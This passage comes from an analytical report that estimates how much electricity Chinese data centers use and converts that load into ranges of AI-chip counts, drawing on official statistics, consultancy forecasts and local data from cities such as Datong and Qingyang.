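| Owned by a search, gaming or platform company for its own use | Internet information services or internet platforms | Inferred from main activity |
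| A bank's server room | Finance | Inferred from the definition of ancillary activity |
| A government body's server room | Public administration | Inferred from the definition of ancillary activity |
| A manufacturer's or research institute's cluster | Manufacturing or research | Inferred from the definition of ancillary activity |

Telecom operators' data centers are the hardest to classify, and they are probably important because the operators run many large ones. The statistics bureau's definitions of internet access, online information and "other" internet services all exclude the basic telecom operators, but its definition of internet data services does not. The standard also allows a single site to count as a separate unit if it has one main activity, runs fairly independently and can produce its own accounts. A telecom operator's cloud campus might qualify as a separate unit and fall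 under internet data services, while servers in one of its telephone exchanges would almost certainly fall under telecommunications.

In practice, the category probably depends on the electricity account. The National Energy Administration's 2018 survey rules, *能源行业监测统计调查制度*, name State Grid and China Southern Power Grid among the companies that must report data to the agency. Staff at those companies presumably assign an industry to each account, perhaps when they connect the customer. A company that rents server space in an office tower might then appear under the landlord's industry. The rules don't list Inner Mongolia Power, which runs a separate grid in western Inner Mongolia, so figures for the computing hub there presumably reach the agency by another route.

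The monthly series for internet data services may leave out some of the largest users of AI chips. A developer that trains models on its own cluster could count as a software company, a search company or a research institute. If it rents the same chips from a cloud provider, the electricity would probably count as internet data services. A shift from owning chips to renting them would therefore raise the monthly series without any change in the amount of training.

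### How much the monthly series misses

If the figures for computing centers are about right, the monthly series missed 92 TWh in 2025, or an average of 10.5 GW. For 2024, the gap between Caixin's 140 TWh and the monthly series is 90 TWh. *China's Data Center Power Demand Could Quadruple by 2030*, a 2026 CarbonCredits.com article, reports that the National Energy Administration put the growth of computing facilities at about 30% in 2025. That implies 131 TWh for 2024 and a gap of 81 TWh.

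On either basis, most of the growth between 2024 and 2025 was in the category for internet data services. Electricity use in that category rose by more than half, from about 50 to 78 TWh, while use by data centers outside it grew by about 14% at most. Perhaps specialist cloud and data-center companies built most of the new AI capacity. Grid companies may also have moved existing accounts into the category as officials took more interest in it, which would raise its reported use without any new demand. In both cases, the monthly growth rates of 35% to 44% probably overstate the growth of all Chinese data centers combined.

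Sinolink's sector total suggests that many of the missing data centers belong to other parts of the economy. If all 170 TWh were counted in the information sector's 193.3 TWh, only 23 TWh would remain for mobile networks, broadcasting and software offices. China has more than four million 5G base stations. At 1 kW each, which is low for a 5G station, four million would use 35 TWh a year. Much of the 170 TWh must therefore be counted under finance, government, manufacturing and other industries, unless the two totals come from incompatible measurements.

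The National Energy Administration may have arrived at 170 TWh by adding up the accounts of known data centers instead of using an industry category. Grid companies can do this. For example, Huanqiu gives a growth rate for a group of 307 data centers in Guangdong. A national list of this kind would be better evidence than the monthly series, but its total would depend on how many small server rooms it included.

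### Outside estimates

The International Energy Agency (IEA) has a lower figure than the Chinese agencies. According to Ye, the IEA put China's share of the world's data-center electricity use at 25% in 2024. *The endgame of computing power is electricity* (Zhao, Qin and Fan, 2025) gives the IEA's world total for that year as about 415 TWh. China's share is then about 104 TWh, or an average of 11.8 GW, which is twice the official series for internet data services but three-quarters of Caixin's 140 TWh. The IEA's figure is a modelled estimate, not a sum of Chinese meter readings. The agency has since added satellite tracking of large AI data centers (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, IEA, 2026), which may improve its coverage of the newest sites.

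The consultancy Rystad Energy, which appears to start from individual projects, estimates that installed capacity was 32 GW at the end of 2025 (Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*). The official count for the same date, 13.73 million standard racks, comes to a similar 34.3 GW of equipment power, but it isn't clear whether Rystad's figure includes cooling.

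Rystad puts data-center consumption in 2025 at 1.2% of national demand. S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026) gives the official national total as 10,368 TWh, so Rystad's share comes to about 124 TWh, or an average load of 14.2 GW. That is less than half of the 32 GW installed, partly because 32 GW is a year-end figure and many sites had operated for only part of the year. Treating installed capacity as load would more than double the estimate of electricity use.

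Rystad's historical figures suggest that its data doesn't cover older and smaller facilities well. Rystad reports average growth of 38% a year over the past five years, which implies consumption of only about 25 TWh in 2020. Zhao, Fan and Han cite a series that had already reached 82.4 TWh in 2019. A database of projects would produce this pattern if it included most new campuses but few of the older server rooms.

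S&P Global's article repeats the National Energy Administration's annual data, including growth of 17% in IT-related industries, and doesn't provide an independent estimate.

The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that data centers use about 2% of China's electricity, according to the CarbonCredits.com article. That is roughly 200 TWh, close to CAICT's figure. Without knowing Wood Mackenzie's method, it is hard to know whether the estimate is independent support or a rounded version of the same Chinese data.

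| Source | Year | TWh | Average load (GW) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Energy Administration, monthly series | 2024 | About 50 | 5.7 | Internet data services |
| National Energy Administration, monthly series | 2025 | About 78 | 8.9 | Internet data services, derived from growth rates |
| IEA | 2024 | About 104 | 11.8 | Data centers |
| Rystad | 2025 | About 124 | 14.2 | Data centers, derived from share of demand |
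| Caixin | 2024 | 140 | 15.9 | Data centers |
| National Energy Administration, annual report | 2025 | 170 | 19.4 | Computing centers |
| CAICT (probably) | 2025 | 196 | 22.4 | Electricity used for computing |
| Wood Mackenzie | 2026 report | About 200 | About 23 | Data centers, derived from share of demand |

Mixing these figures can cause errors even within one article. Caixin gives 140 TWh for 2024, then quotes a BloombergNEF analyst's forecast of 400 TWh for 2035, "around four times" the 2024 level. Four times 140 is 560, so the analyst must have started from about 100 TWh, close to the IEA's figure.

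The best available estimate of electricity use by all Chinese data centers in 2025 is 170 to 196 TWh. Chinese agencies have access to meters and facility records that outsiders lack, and the rack counts are consistent with their figures. Estimating 2026 takes some guesswork. If consumption grew another 30% from 170 TWh, the average load for the year would be about 25 GW. Scaling October's 13.3 GW by the 2025 ratio of 170 to 78 gives 29 GW, but this is probably too high because the consumption covered by the monthly series has been growing faster than the rest.

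### How far definitions move the forecasts for 2030

The forecasts for 2030 differ far more than the figures for 2025. Rystad expects 289 TWh (an average load of 33 GW), while the National Energy Administration expects about 800 TWh (91 GW). Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, reports a similar official projection alongside the agency's June 2026 energy plan, with computing accounting for about 6% of national electricity consumption in 2030.

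| Forecaster | 2025 starting point (TWh) | 2030 forecast (TWh) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rystad | About 124 | 289 | 2.3 times |
| CAICT | 196 | 500, or 700 if AI use grows explosively | 2.6 to 3.6 times |
| Wood Mackenzie | About 200 | 774 | Nearly 4 times |
| National Energy Administration | 170 | 800 | 4.7 times |

Different definitions explain only part of the gap between the forecasts. If Rystad had started from 170 TWh and kept its own growth rate, it would have forecast about 400 TWh. The remaining gap of 400 TWh comes from different expectations about growth. Rystad deliberately includes only projects already announced and says that more are likely to follow. Wood Mackenzie and the National Energy Administration reach similar totals, but they start from different levels and use different growth rates, so they agree less than their totals suggest.

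*人工智能发展下算力的电力需求测算方法研究* (2024), a Chinese journal article, takes the opposite approach and estimates electricity demand from computing capacity and efficiency. It forecasts 800 to 1,500 TWh for 2030. Any error in the capacity totals carries over into this estimate, so it can't serve as an independent check on them.

### Other gaps in the electricity data

None of the official national figures separates AI from other computing. The closest substitute is Rystad's estimate that AI and high-performance computing make up 39% of installed data-center capacity in 2026. Applying that share to the 2025 range of 170 to 196 TWh gives 66 to 76 TWh, or an average of about 8 to 9 GW. But the 39% is a share of capacity, not consumption, and it includes scientific supercomputers. AI servers may also run closer to their rated power than other servers, which would make their share of consumption higher.

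Some data centers get part of their power directly from wind and solar farms or hydroelectric plants. How much of this power the statistics include is unclear, since the grid companies may not meter it. Sinolink lists two off-grid projects in Qinghai and a site where 2,000 Chinese AI chips run inside a hydroelectric station. Zhao, Fan and Han describe a larger example, a data center in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Its operator, Centrin Data, generates 0.85 TWh a year for its own use.

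The amounts are still small compared with the national totals. Centrin's 0.85 TWh is about 0.5% of 170 TWh, so leaving out ten projects of that size would make the statistics about 5% too low. Rystad also finds that Chinese operators rely mainly on the grid. But the undercount could grow. Huanqiu reports that the government issued rules in May 2026 that let several users share a direct line from a renewable plant and give computing facilities priority.

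Revisions cause a smaller error. The National Bureau of Statistics describes all data in its 2025 annual communiqué as preliminary, and the monthly power figures may also change. A 2025 level derived from a 2026 growth rate is the level the agency used for its comparison, which may differ from the one it first published. The estimate of 78 TWh for internet data services in 2025 has this weakness.

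Officials also tend to publish growth rates without levels, and the category can change from one release to the next. Xinhua's *China's power use up 2.5 pct in Q1* (2025) reports growth of 25.7% for the whole "internet and related services" division. That rate is for average daily use, which adjusts for the extra day in February 2024; the unadjusted rate would be about 24%. For the full year, Huanqiu (2026) reports growth of 17.0% for the information sector and more than 30% for internet and related services. The 2026 releases give rates for internet data services.

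Sinolink reports that data-center electricity use grew 17.0% in 2025 and 46.2% in the first two months of 2026, but it seems to have combined rates for two different categories. The 17.0% is for the whole information sector. The 46.2% is almost certainly for internet data services, a much narrower category, because it is close to that category's 44% growth in the first half of 2026. Combining the two rates in one series shows an acceleration that may not have happened.

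## Converting electricity into a number of AI chips

Three figures turn data-center electricity into a number of AI chips:

H100-equivalents = average load × AI share ÷ facility power per H100-equivalent.

The average load is the average power that all data centers draw from the grid. The AI share is the fraction of that load that runs and cools AI servers. Facility power per H100-equivalent is the power a data center draws at the meter to run one H100's worth of peak speed. For example, if 30% of a 1 GW load goes to AI, that 300,000 kW is enough for 100,000 H100-equivalents at 3 kW each.

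Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI computing, uses the same approach for single clusters. When it knows a cluster's power capacity but not its chip type, it sometimes estimates the computing speed from the speed per watt of the chips the operator most likely has. This is much easier for a cluster than for a country, because nearly all of a cluster's power goes to AI and it usually has only one or two types of chip. Nobody seems to have published an estimate for all of China using this method. The chip totals below are therefore new calculations from published inputs, and the sources of those inputs haven't endorsed them.

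### Power per H100-equivalent

Epoch AI estimates the power needs of all the world's AI chips by taking each chip's rated power, roughly the most it can draw for a sustained period, and multiplying it by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other overhead. The H100's rated power is 700 W, the highest setting that *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) tested in a study of power limits on Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's method therefore gives 1.75 kW per H100.

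The 2.5 multiplier comes from a data center with GB200 NVL72 systems, Nvidia racks of 72 newer chips, so it may not suit older servers. For its data on clusters, Epoch AI instead multiplies chip power by 1.82 to include other computing equipment, then by the PUE. By this method, an H100 needs 1.45 kW at a PUE of 1.14, the average for American AI data centers in 2023, and 1.81 kW at China's average of 1.42. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses a lower total of "roughly twice" chip power, or 1.4 kW. The 2.5 multiplier gives 1.75 kW, which is reasonable for an average Chinese site but probably too high for the newest ones. Energy Connects' *Rystad*, a news article on the consultancy's forecast, gives PUE limits of 1.25 for new large data centers and 1.2 for projects in the national hubs.

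Servers also draw less than their rated power in practice. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which a server with eight H100s peaked at 8.4 kW during training, 18% below its 10.2 kW rating. At that peak and a PUE of 1.42, each H100 would need about 1.5 kW.

Many of the chips in China need far more power than an H100 for the same speed. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's speed, but its rated power is 400 W, more than half the H100's. With the 2.5 multiplier, each H20 needs 1 kW, so the 6.7 H20s that match one H100 need 6.7 kW. This may be too low, because the multiplier scales overhead with the chip's power, but an H20 server still needs processors, fans and network cards. If these drew as much power as they do in an H100 server, the total would be about 9 kW at China's average PUE.

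Huawei's chips mostly fall between the H100 and the H20. The best-documented system is the CloudMatrix 384, the cloud version of the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, it draws about 559 kW, including networking and storage, and has a peak speed of 300 PFLOPS. That is 1.84 kW per H100-equivalent before cooling, or 2.6 kW at China's average PUE. The figures come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) puts the system's power use per operation at 2.5 times that of the GB200 NVL72. The Tom's Hardware numbers give a ratio of 2.3, a small difference compared with the other uncertainties here.

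The older Ascend 910B's power use is harder to estimate because Huawei hasn't published its rated power. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) uses a third-party estimate of 400 W. The chip's speed depends on the version, and Epoch AI gives a range of 280 to 400 TFLOPS (trillion operations per second) in 16-bit arithmetic. With the 2.5 multiplier, these figures give 2.5 to 3.5 kW per H100-equivalent.

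According to Huawei, a cabinet of 64 Ascend 950DT chips in its newest large system uses about 100 kW and reaches 31.1 PFLOPS in FP16. At China's average PUE, this is 4.5 kW per H100-equivalent, well above the figure for the 910C chips in the CloudMatrix, though the 100 kW may be closer to maximum than typical use. Lockwood's *Ascend 910* describes a related card with a 950PR chip that draws under 600 W for 425 TFLOPS. With the 2.5 multiplier, that is at most 3.5 kW per H100-equivalent.

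Huawei has made little progress in reducing power per H100-equivalent since its first generation. A Huawei (2021) data sheet gives 5.6 kW for a server with a peak speed of 2.56 PFLOPS, which is about 3.1 kW per H100-equivalent with facility overhead. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 needs 1.1 kW per H100-equivalent.

| Hardware | Calculation | Facility power per H100-equivalent (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 145 kW for 180 PFLOPS, times PUE of 1.42 | 1.1 |
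| Nvidia H100 | 700 W × 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 400 W × 2.5, for 280 to 400 TFLOPS | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 559 kW for 300 PFLOPS, times PUE of 1.42 | 2.6 |
| Nvidia A100 or A800 | 400 W × 2.5, for 312 TFLOPS | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR card | Under 600 W × 2.5, for 425 TFLOPS | Up to 3.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | About 100 kW for 31.1 PFLOPS, times PUE of 1.42 | 4.5 |
| Nvidia H20 | 400 W × 2.5, for 15% of an H100's speed | 6.7 |

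These figures average about 3 kW when weighted by ChinaTalk's counts of Nvidia and Huawei chips in China, with all smuggled chips treated as H100s. H20s provide 14% of the computing power in this calculation but use 31% of the electricity. If smuggling were at the top of ChinaTalk's range, the average would fall to about 2.5 kW.

The world average is about half as high, at about 1.5 kW per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, and ChinaTalk cites Epoch's estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Applying that ratio to China would give about twice as many H100-equivalents for the same electricity.

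### The AI share of the load

The closest published figure for the AI share in China is Rystad's 39% of installed capacity in 2026. Rystad expects this to reach 48% by 2030, according to Energy Connects.

Gartner (2026) forecasts that AI servers worldwide will use 175 of the 565 TWh that data centers consume in 2026, or 31%. This share excludes the electricity used by cooling and other infrastructure, which Gartner counts separately at 195 TWh. The power figures above include it, so the AI share in the formula must too. Dividing the 195 TWh between AI and conventional servers in proportion to their electricity use raises the AI share to 47%. This is probably a little high, since AI data centers tend to have more efficient cooling than others.

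The share is also changing quickly. The same calculation with Gartner's figures gives 33% for 2025 and about 21% for 2024, with the 2024 figure derived from Gartner's growth rates. Combining one year's AI share with another year's electricity total could therefore make the estimate of AI electricity use wrong by a third or more.

AI probably accounts for a smaller share of data-center electricity in China than it does worldwide. The IEA estimates that China used about a quarter of the world's data-center electricity in 2024, but ChinaTalk estimates that it has only about an eighth of the world's AI computing power, and more than a third of that is in other countries. The high power needs of the chips in China explain only part of the difference.

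An electricity estimate is useful as a check on counts of China's AI chips only if the AI share of the total load comes from a separate source. If the share is calculated by multiplying a chip count by the chips' power needs and dividing by the total load, the formula returns the original chip count. At present, the separate sources are forecasts by consultancies. A range of 15% to 40% allows for China's AI share being well below the world average or close to it.

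### The resulting range

For the load, 22 GW is a reasonable middle value, between the official average of 19.4 GW for 2025 and roughly 25 GW for 2026. The lowest result comes from an AI share of 15% and a stock made up entirely of H20s:

22,000,000 kW × 0.15 ÷ 6.7 kW ≈ 0.5 million H100-equivalents.

The highest comes from a share of 40% and a stock made up entirely of H100s:

22,000,000 kW × 0.40 ÷ 1.75 kW ≈ 5.0 million H100-equivalents.

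With a 30% share and the 3 kW average for China's mix of chips, the result is 2.2 million, the same as the official total for June 2026. The match is partly luck, because there is no strong reason to prefer 30% to 20%, which would give 1.5 million.

The table below changes one input at a time and keeps the other two at their middle values.

| Input | Range | Result (millions of H100-equivalents) | High result ÷ low result |
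|---|---|---|---|
| Average load | 19 to 25 GW | 1.9 to 2.5 | 1.3 |
| AI share | 15% to 40% | 1.1 to 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Facility power per H100-equivalent | 1.75 to 6.7 kW | 1.0 to 3.8 | 3.8 |

Power per H100-equivalent contributes most to the range, but it is the easiest input to narrow. China has large numbers of both H20s and faster chips, so the average can't be close to either end. If the average is between 2.5 and 4 kW, the full range shrinks to between 0.8 and 3.5 million H100-equivalents, and the AI share becomes the largest source of error. The disagreement over total electricity use matters much less, even though it gets more attention.

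Even the narrower range is wider than the 1.1 to 3.2 million compatible with the official EFLOPS total. Electricity use therefore can't show whether the official total is, say, 30% too high, but it can rule out some extreme claims about China's computing power. For example, 10 million H100-equivalents running at full power would need about 30 GW at 3 kW each, more than all of China's data centers use.

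### Idle chips

The formula divides the electricity that data centers used by the power that chips need at full load. The result is the number of H100-equivalents that would use this much electricity if they ran at full load all year. Chips are idle some of the time, so the installed number is higher.

How much higher depends on the power idle chips draw. An H100 with no program loaded drew 72 W in tests for *The Model Parking Tax* (2026), about 10% of its rated power. Loading a program raised this to 122 W, even though the chip did no work. Readings from H100s in a production system were similar, at 75 W and 146 W. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) also reports that all six types of hardware it studied can keep drawing extra power while a loaded program is idle.

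The rest of the server saves less power when idle. *Improving the Energy Efficiency of High Throughput Computing* (2026) measured two servers without AI chips, which drew 54% and 66% of their maximum power when idle. If the processors, fans and other parts of an eight-chip H100 server behave the same way, the whole server would draw about 3 to 4 kW when idle, or 30% to 39% of its 10.2 kW rating.

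A correction for idle time follows from this. If servers are busy for a share *u* of the time and draw a fraction *i* of their full power when idle, then

installed H100-equivalents = result of the formula ÷ (*u* + (1 − *u*) × *i*).

Suppose the formula gives 2.2 million chips, the servers are busy half the time, and an idle server draws a third of its full power. The installed total is then 3.3 million. If operators switch idle servers off, *i* is zero and the total is 4.4 million. Chips still in a warehouse, or in a data center without a grid connection, use no electricity, so no correction based on meter readings can account for them.

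Even busy servers don't always run at full power, and how close they get depends on the type of work. Another study that Vercellino and colleagues cite found that training clusters had only about 3% headroom below their power limits, because all the chips reach peak power at the same time, while inference clusters had about 21%. A given amount of electricity could therefore support more chips if they mainly serve users than if they mainly train models.

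Electricity use is therefore better evidence of how much computing equipment China is running than of how much it owns. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* makes the related argument that plentiful electricity does not by itself give China usable AI capacity.

### Working from growth

An analyst can avoid part of the AI-share problem by looking only at growth in data-center load. Conventional servers use about the same amount of electricity each year (Gartner expects their use to grow 1.2% worldwide in 2026), so most of the growth probably comes from AI.

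Going by the figures in Xinhua, internet data services used about 15 TWh more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, an increase of 3.5 GW in average load. Between June 2025 and June 2026, official intelligent computing power rose by 1,397 EFLOPS, or 1.41 million H100-equivalents. At full power, this much new capacity would need:

- 2.5 GW if it were all H100s
- 3.7 GW if it were all Ascend 910Cs
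- 4.2 GW at the 3 kW average for China's mix of chips
- 9.4 GW if it were all H20s

The electricity and computing figures aren't quite comparable, because the first is the difference between two half-year averages and the second is the difference between totals on two dates. Assuming that the published totals for March and June 2025 represent the first half of that year, average official computing power was about 1,120 EFLOPS higher in the first half of 2026, or 1.13 million H100-equivalents. An increase of 3.5 GW would supply each H100-equivalent with 3.1 kW, almost exactly the average for China's chips.

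The reported growth in computing power is therefore physically possible, but only if nearly all the new electricity in this category went to AI, or if many of the new chips are in data centers outside the category. The second is likely true to some extent. If the electricity use of all computing centers grows 30% in 2026 from 170 TWh, their average load will rise by 5.8 GW, and 1.41 million H100-equivalents at 3 kW each would use about three-quarters of that increase.

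The large base of conventional servers alone could explain why computing power rose 177% while electricity use rose only 44%. If AI accounted for a quarter of the category's load in the first half of 2025 and the rest stayed flat, a 177% rise in AI load would raise the total by 44%. AI would make up about 48% of the load a year later. That is above Rystad's 39% for all Chinese data centers, though many of the newest AI sites may be in this category.

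Newer chips also help explain the difference. Nvidia sold the H20 in China until April 2025, so the chips added after that probably needed less power per unit of speed than those already installed. Suppose the stock in June 2025 averaged 4 kW per H100-equivalent and the additions averaged 2.6 kW, like the Ascend 910C. AI load would then have risen about 115% while computing power rose 177%. This effect may not last, because Epoch AI estimates that half of the 1.5 million AI chips Huawei will make in 2026 are 950PRs, which may need more power per unit of speed than the 910C. Better cooling explains very little. China's average PUE fell from 1.48 in 2023 (according to Caixin) to 1.42 in mid-2025, which saves only about 4% of the electricity.

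If the statistics counted a larger share of capacity over the year, true computing power grew at a slower rate than reported, but the new chips wouldn't necessarily need less power. For example, if the share counted rose from 50% to 70%, the true total rose by about 1,545 EFLOPS, more than the reported 1,397, because the uncounted capacity was also growing. If the share doubled from 35% to 70%, the true increase was only about 870 EFLOPS, which would need 2.6 GW at 3 kW per H100-equivalent.

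The official total may also include chips that are not yet running. Epoch AI warns that its sales data have the same problem, since chips can take time to go online after delivery. Every 100 EFLOPS that officials count too early would draw about 0.3 GW at full power once running, so a few hundred EFLOPS would noticeably affect the comparison.

The figures for September 2026 make these last explanations more important. The average load of internet data services was about 3.6 GW higher than in September 2025, while official computing power had risen by about 1,540 EFLOPS, or 1.56 million H100-equivalents. Even if all the extra electricity went to AI, it would supply only 2.3 kW per H100-equivalent, less than any of the Huawei chips in the table need at full power. At 3 kW each, the added H100-equivalents would need 4.7 GW, so about 1.1 GW of this load would have to be in data centers outside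 the internet data services category or belong to chips that were idle, not yet running or newly counted.

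## Provincial and city data and the East Data West Computing hubs

The AI share of China's data-center electricity use is uncertain by a factor of almost three. Local data might narrow this range, because some cities publish electricity use, rack and server counts, and computing power for a handful of large campuses, which analysts can cross-check. Many of these cities belong to the East Data West Computing program or compete with its members for customers.

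### The program and the reporting it generates

*More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) lists the eight hub regions and ten data-center clusters that China named when it launched the program in February 2022. Despite the program's name, three of the hubs are in the east.

| Hub | Clusters | Part of China |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | East |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | East (Wuhu's province, Anhui, counts as central) |
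| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | East |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | West |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | West |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | West |
| Gansu | Qingyang | West |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | West |

The plan is to keep urgent work near the big eastern cities and send work that can wait to the west, where land and power are cheaper and the air is cooler. Ye's examples of work that can wait are offline analysis and backup storage. AI training also tolerates delay, so in principle it suits the west. But an executive at a computing company told Zhao and colleagues that sending a training dataset across the country by network could take months, and that companies sometimes ship hard drives instead. Hanso says a private line of one gigabit per second rents for about 160,000 yuan a month, which can be 75% of the cost of some computing tasks. A data center's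 location in the west is therefore weak evidence that it trains models.

Ma (2026) argues in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* that the government now also wants the program's western data centers to use up surplus wind and solar power. The five-year energy plan of June 2026 treats computing as an electrical load that planners have to fit into the power system, whereas the previous plan treated data centers as infrastructure to build.

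New data centers in the hubs must get more than 80% of their power from green sources, so local officials tend to publish green shares. CCTV News reports a share of more than 85% for the Horinger cluster, and Zhao and colleagues report more than 65% for a large cloud computing park in Zhongwei. Calculating such a share requires knowing total electricity use, but sources rarely give the total alongside it. For Beijing, People's Posts and Telecommunications News reports that data centers used 534 million kilowatt-hours of green electricity in the first quarter of 2025, but not what share that was. With both the share and the amount for the same place and period, we could calculate total electricity use.

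### Datong: what a city's electricity bill can reveal

Datong, a coal city in Shanxi province, has one of the fullest local records. It isn't one of the ten clusters, though it competes for the same Beijing customers as Zhangjiakou. Zhao and colleagues report that Datong's computing industry used more than 6 TWh in 2025, about 40% more than in 2024, and made up 26.2% of the local grid's load. The average load was

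6,000,000,000 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 0.68 GW.

This is about 3.5% of the 170 TWh that all of China's computing centers used that year.

The city's other figures fit this well. The Datong Municipal Government's new five-year plan, *大同市国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), lists nearly 1 GW of equipment capacity, 758,000 servers and a rack fill rate above 90%. In People's Daily's *发挥资源优势 推动算电协同* (2026), the head of the city's data bureau said Datong had over 410,000 standard racks, with 92% filled. At 2.5 kW each, those racks have a combined rating of 1.03 GW.

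The actual draw is much lower. If Datong's PUE is 1.25, the equipment used an average of 0.55 GW, or 1.3 kW per standard rack. Nationally, CAICT and Horinger New Area's *中国绿色算力发展研究报告（2024年）* (2024) gives 150 TWh of electricity use for 8.1 million racks in 2023. At that year's average PUE of 1.48, each rack's equipment drew an average of 1.4 kW. Datong's racks are therefore about as heavily used as the national average, but this doesn't show what equipment they contain, because a standard rack is a unit of power.

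If all of Datong's load went to AI, it could support about 228,000 H100-equivalents at 3 kW each. The real figure must be far lower, because the load averages 0.9 kW per server, including cooling, while a server with eight H100s can draw more than 8 kW before cooling, so the great majority of the machines must be ordinary servers.

The AI share of the electricity is harder to estimate, because a small number of AI servers can use a lot of it. If an AI server needs 10 kW at the meter and an ordinary one needs 0.8 kW, AI servers would be about 1% of Datong's machines and use 12% of its data-center electricity. If ordinary servers need only 0.5 kW, AI servers would be 4% of the machines and use 47% of the electricity. At 3 kW per H100-equivalent, Datong would have roughly 28,000 to 107,000 H100-equivalents. This range is no narrower than the national one, even though Datong publishes more data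 than almost any other city.

Datong's own claim is near the bottom of this range. *Datong accelerates development in China's computing power sector* (Zhu and Zhou, 2025) quotes the mayor as saying in September 2025 that the city had nearly 25,000 PFLOPS, or 25 EFLOPS. If that figure is in FP16 and counts only AI chips, it equals about 25,000 H100-equivalents, which would use 11% of the city's data-center load. The claimed capacity is also 2.4% of the official national total for that month, while Datong has 3.0% of the country's racks. These proportions are plausible for a city with slightly less AI than average, but the mayor gave no number format, so they could also be a coincidence.

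The electricity figures are more consistent than the investment figures. The mayor put investment in the industry at 77.3 billion yuan, and the figure in the five-year plan is more than 70 billion. But six months after the mayor spoke, the head of the data bureau put investment in computing centers at just over 30 billion. Perhaps only the larger totals include the tenants' servers. The 6 TWh figure appears in both Caixin's reporting and the city's plan, and the mayor's 4.3 TWh for 2024 matches the 40% growth rate. All of these figures may come from the same office, but electricity use is metered and billed.

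### Other local power figures

Zhangjiakou, among the program's clusters closest to Beijing, publishes less data. Zhao and colleagues report that data centers use nearly 30% of the city's electricity. They are therefore a major local industry, but calculating their load requires the city's total electricity consumption. If Zhangjiakou's data centers used as much electricity as Datong's, the city's total would be about 20 TWh.

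Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) estimates that an Alibaba data center in Zhangjiakou has 169 MW of equipment power and about 32,000 H100-equivalents, probably in the form of H20s. That is 5.3 kW per H100-equivalent before cooling, or 6.6 kW at a PUE of 1.25, close to the 6.7 kW calculated earlier for H20s. This agreement doesn't independently confirm the earlier figure, because Epoch AI worked out the computing power partly from the site's power and the chips' efficiency.

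The same site shows why EFLOPS figures for Zhangjiakou should state their number format. Alibaba's 32,000 H100-equivalents come to about 32 EFLOPS in FP16. Hanso gives a 2024 total of 22.8 EFLOPS for all of Zhangjiakou, but in FP32. An H20 is a little over three times faster in FP16 than in FP32, so Alibaba's site would be only about 10 EFLOPS in FP32, which fits within the city's total. A reader who missed the difference in format would conclude that this one data center had more computing power than the whole city.

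Power authorities in Gui'an had to build a 500-kilovolt substation to double the area's grid capacity, according to Zhao and colleagues. This doesn't mean that data centers there doubled their electricity use, because capacity is only an upper limit on demand and grid companies build in room for growth. Reported consumption is a better measure. CCTV reported that Gui'an's data centers used 3.367 TWh in the first ten months of 2026, which averages 0.46 GW over 7,296 hours, or about two-thirds of Datong's load in 2025.

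Grid approvals reveal more about single sites. 大同市生态环境局's *关于火山云太行算力中心项目二期工程220kV输变电工程环境影响报告表的批复* (2025) is Datong's environmental approval for a substation that serves only the second phase of the Huoshanyun Taihang computing center. The substation has three transformers of 150 megavolt-amperes each, one of them a spare, and two new lines to the grid. The two working transformers can deliver at most about 300 MW. That is 44% of the average load of all Datong's data centers in 2025 and enough for 100,000 H100-equivalents at 3 kW each.

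The approval names the owner, the counties and the substations at the other end of the lines, none of which appear in national statistics. Ordinary substations take three to five years to plan and build, compared with 8 to 24 months for a large computing center, so documents like this can also give early notice of a new site. They don't show when the site will start drawing power or what its servers will be used for. Zhao and colleagues report that even the grid companies have little information about operations inside private data centers, so they struggle to forecast demand.

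### Testing local compute claims

Several cities and provinces publish figures for their computing power but not for their electricity use. The table converts their claims into H100-equivalents, assuming each figure is in FP16 and covers only AI chips, and shows the facility power they would need at 3 kW per H100-equivalent. All the targets except Hohhot's are in Hanso's report.

| Place | Figure (EFLOPS) | H100-equivalents | Power at full load (GW) |
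|---|---|---|---|
| Datong, September 2025 | 25 | 25,000 | 0.08 |
| Qingyang, 2025 | Over 50 | 51,000 | 0.15 |
| Jiangsu, end-2025 | 65.5 | 66,000 | 0.20 |
| Hohhot, reported June 2026 | 120 | 121,000 | 0.36 |
| Guizhou, target for 2025 | 150 | 152,000 | 0.46 |
| Hohhot, target for end-2026 | Over 400 | 404,000 | 1.2 |
| Zhongwei, target for 2027 | 800 | 809,000 | 2.4 |

Qingyang, the Gansu cluster, is the best one to test because its computing power and racks appear together. People's Posts and Telecommunications News gives it more than 50 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power and 31,000 standard racks. The racks' total rating is

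31,000 × 2.5 kW = 77.5 MW,

which leaves about 1.5 kW of equipment power for each H100-equivalent. Cooling is not part of this figure, so the right comparison is with computing equipment alone. Using the same method as before, an H100 needs about 1.3 kW and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 needs 1.84 kW per H100-equivalent. H20s would need almost 5 kW.

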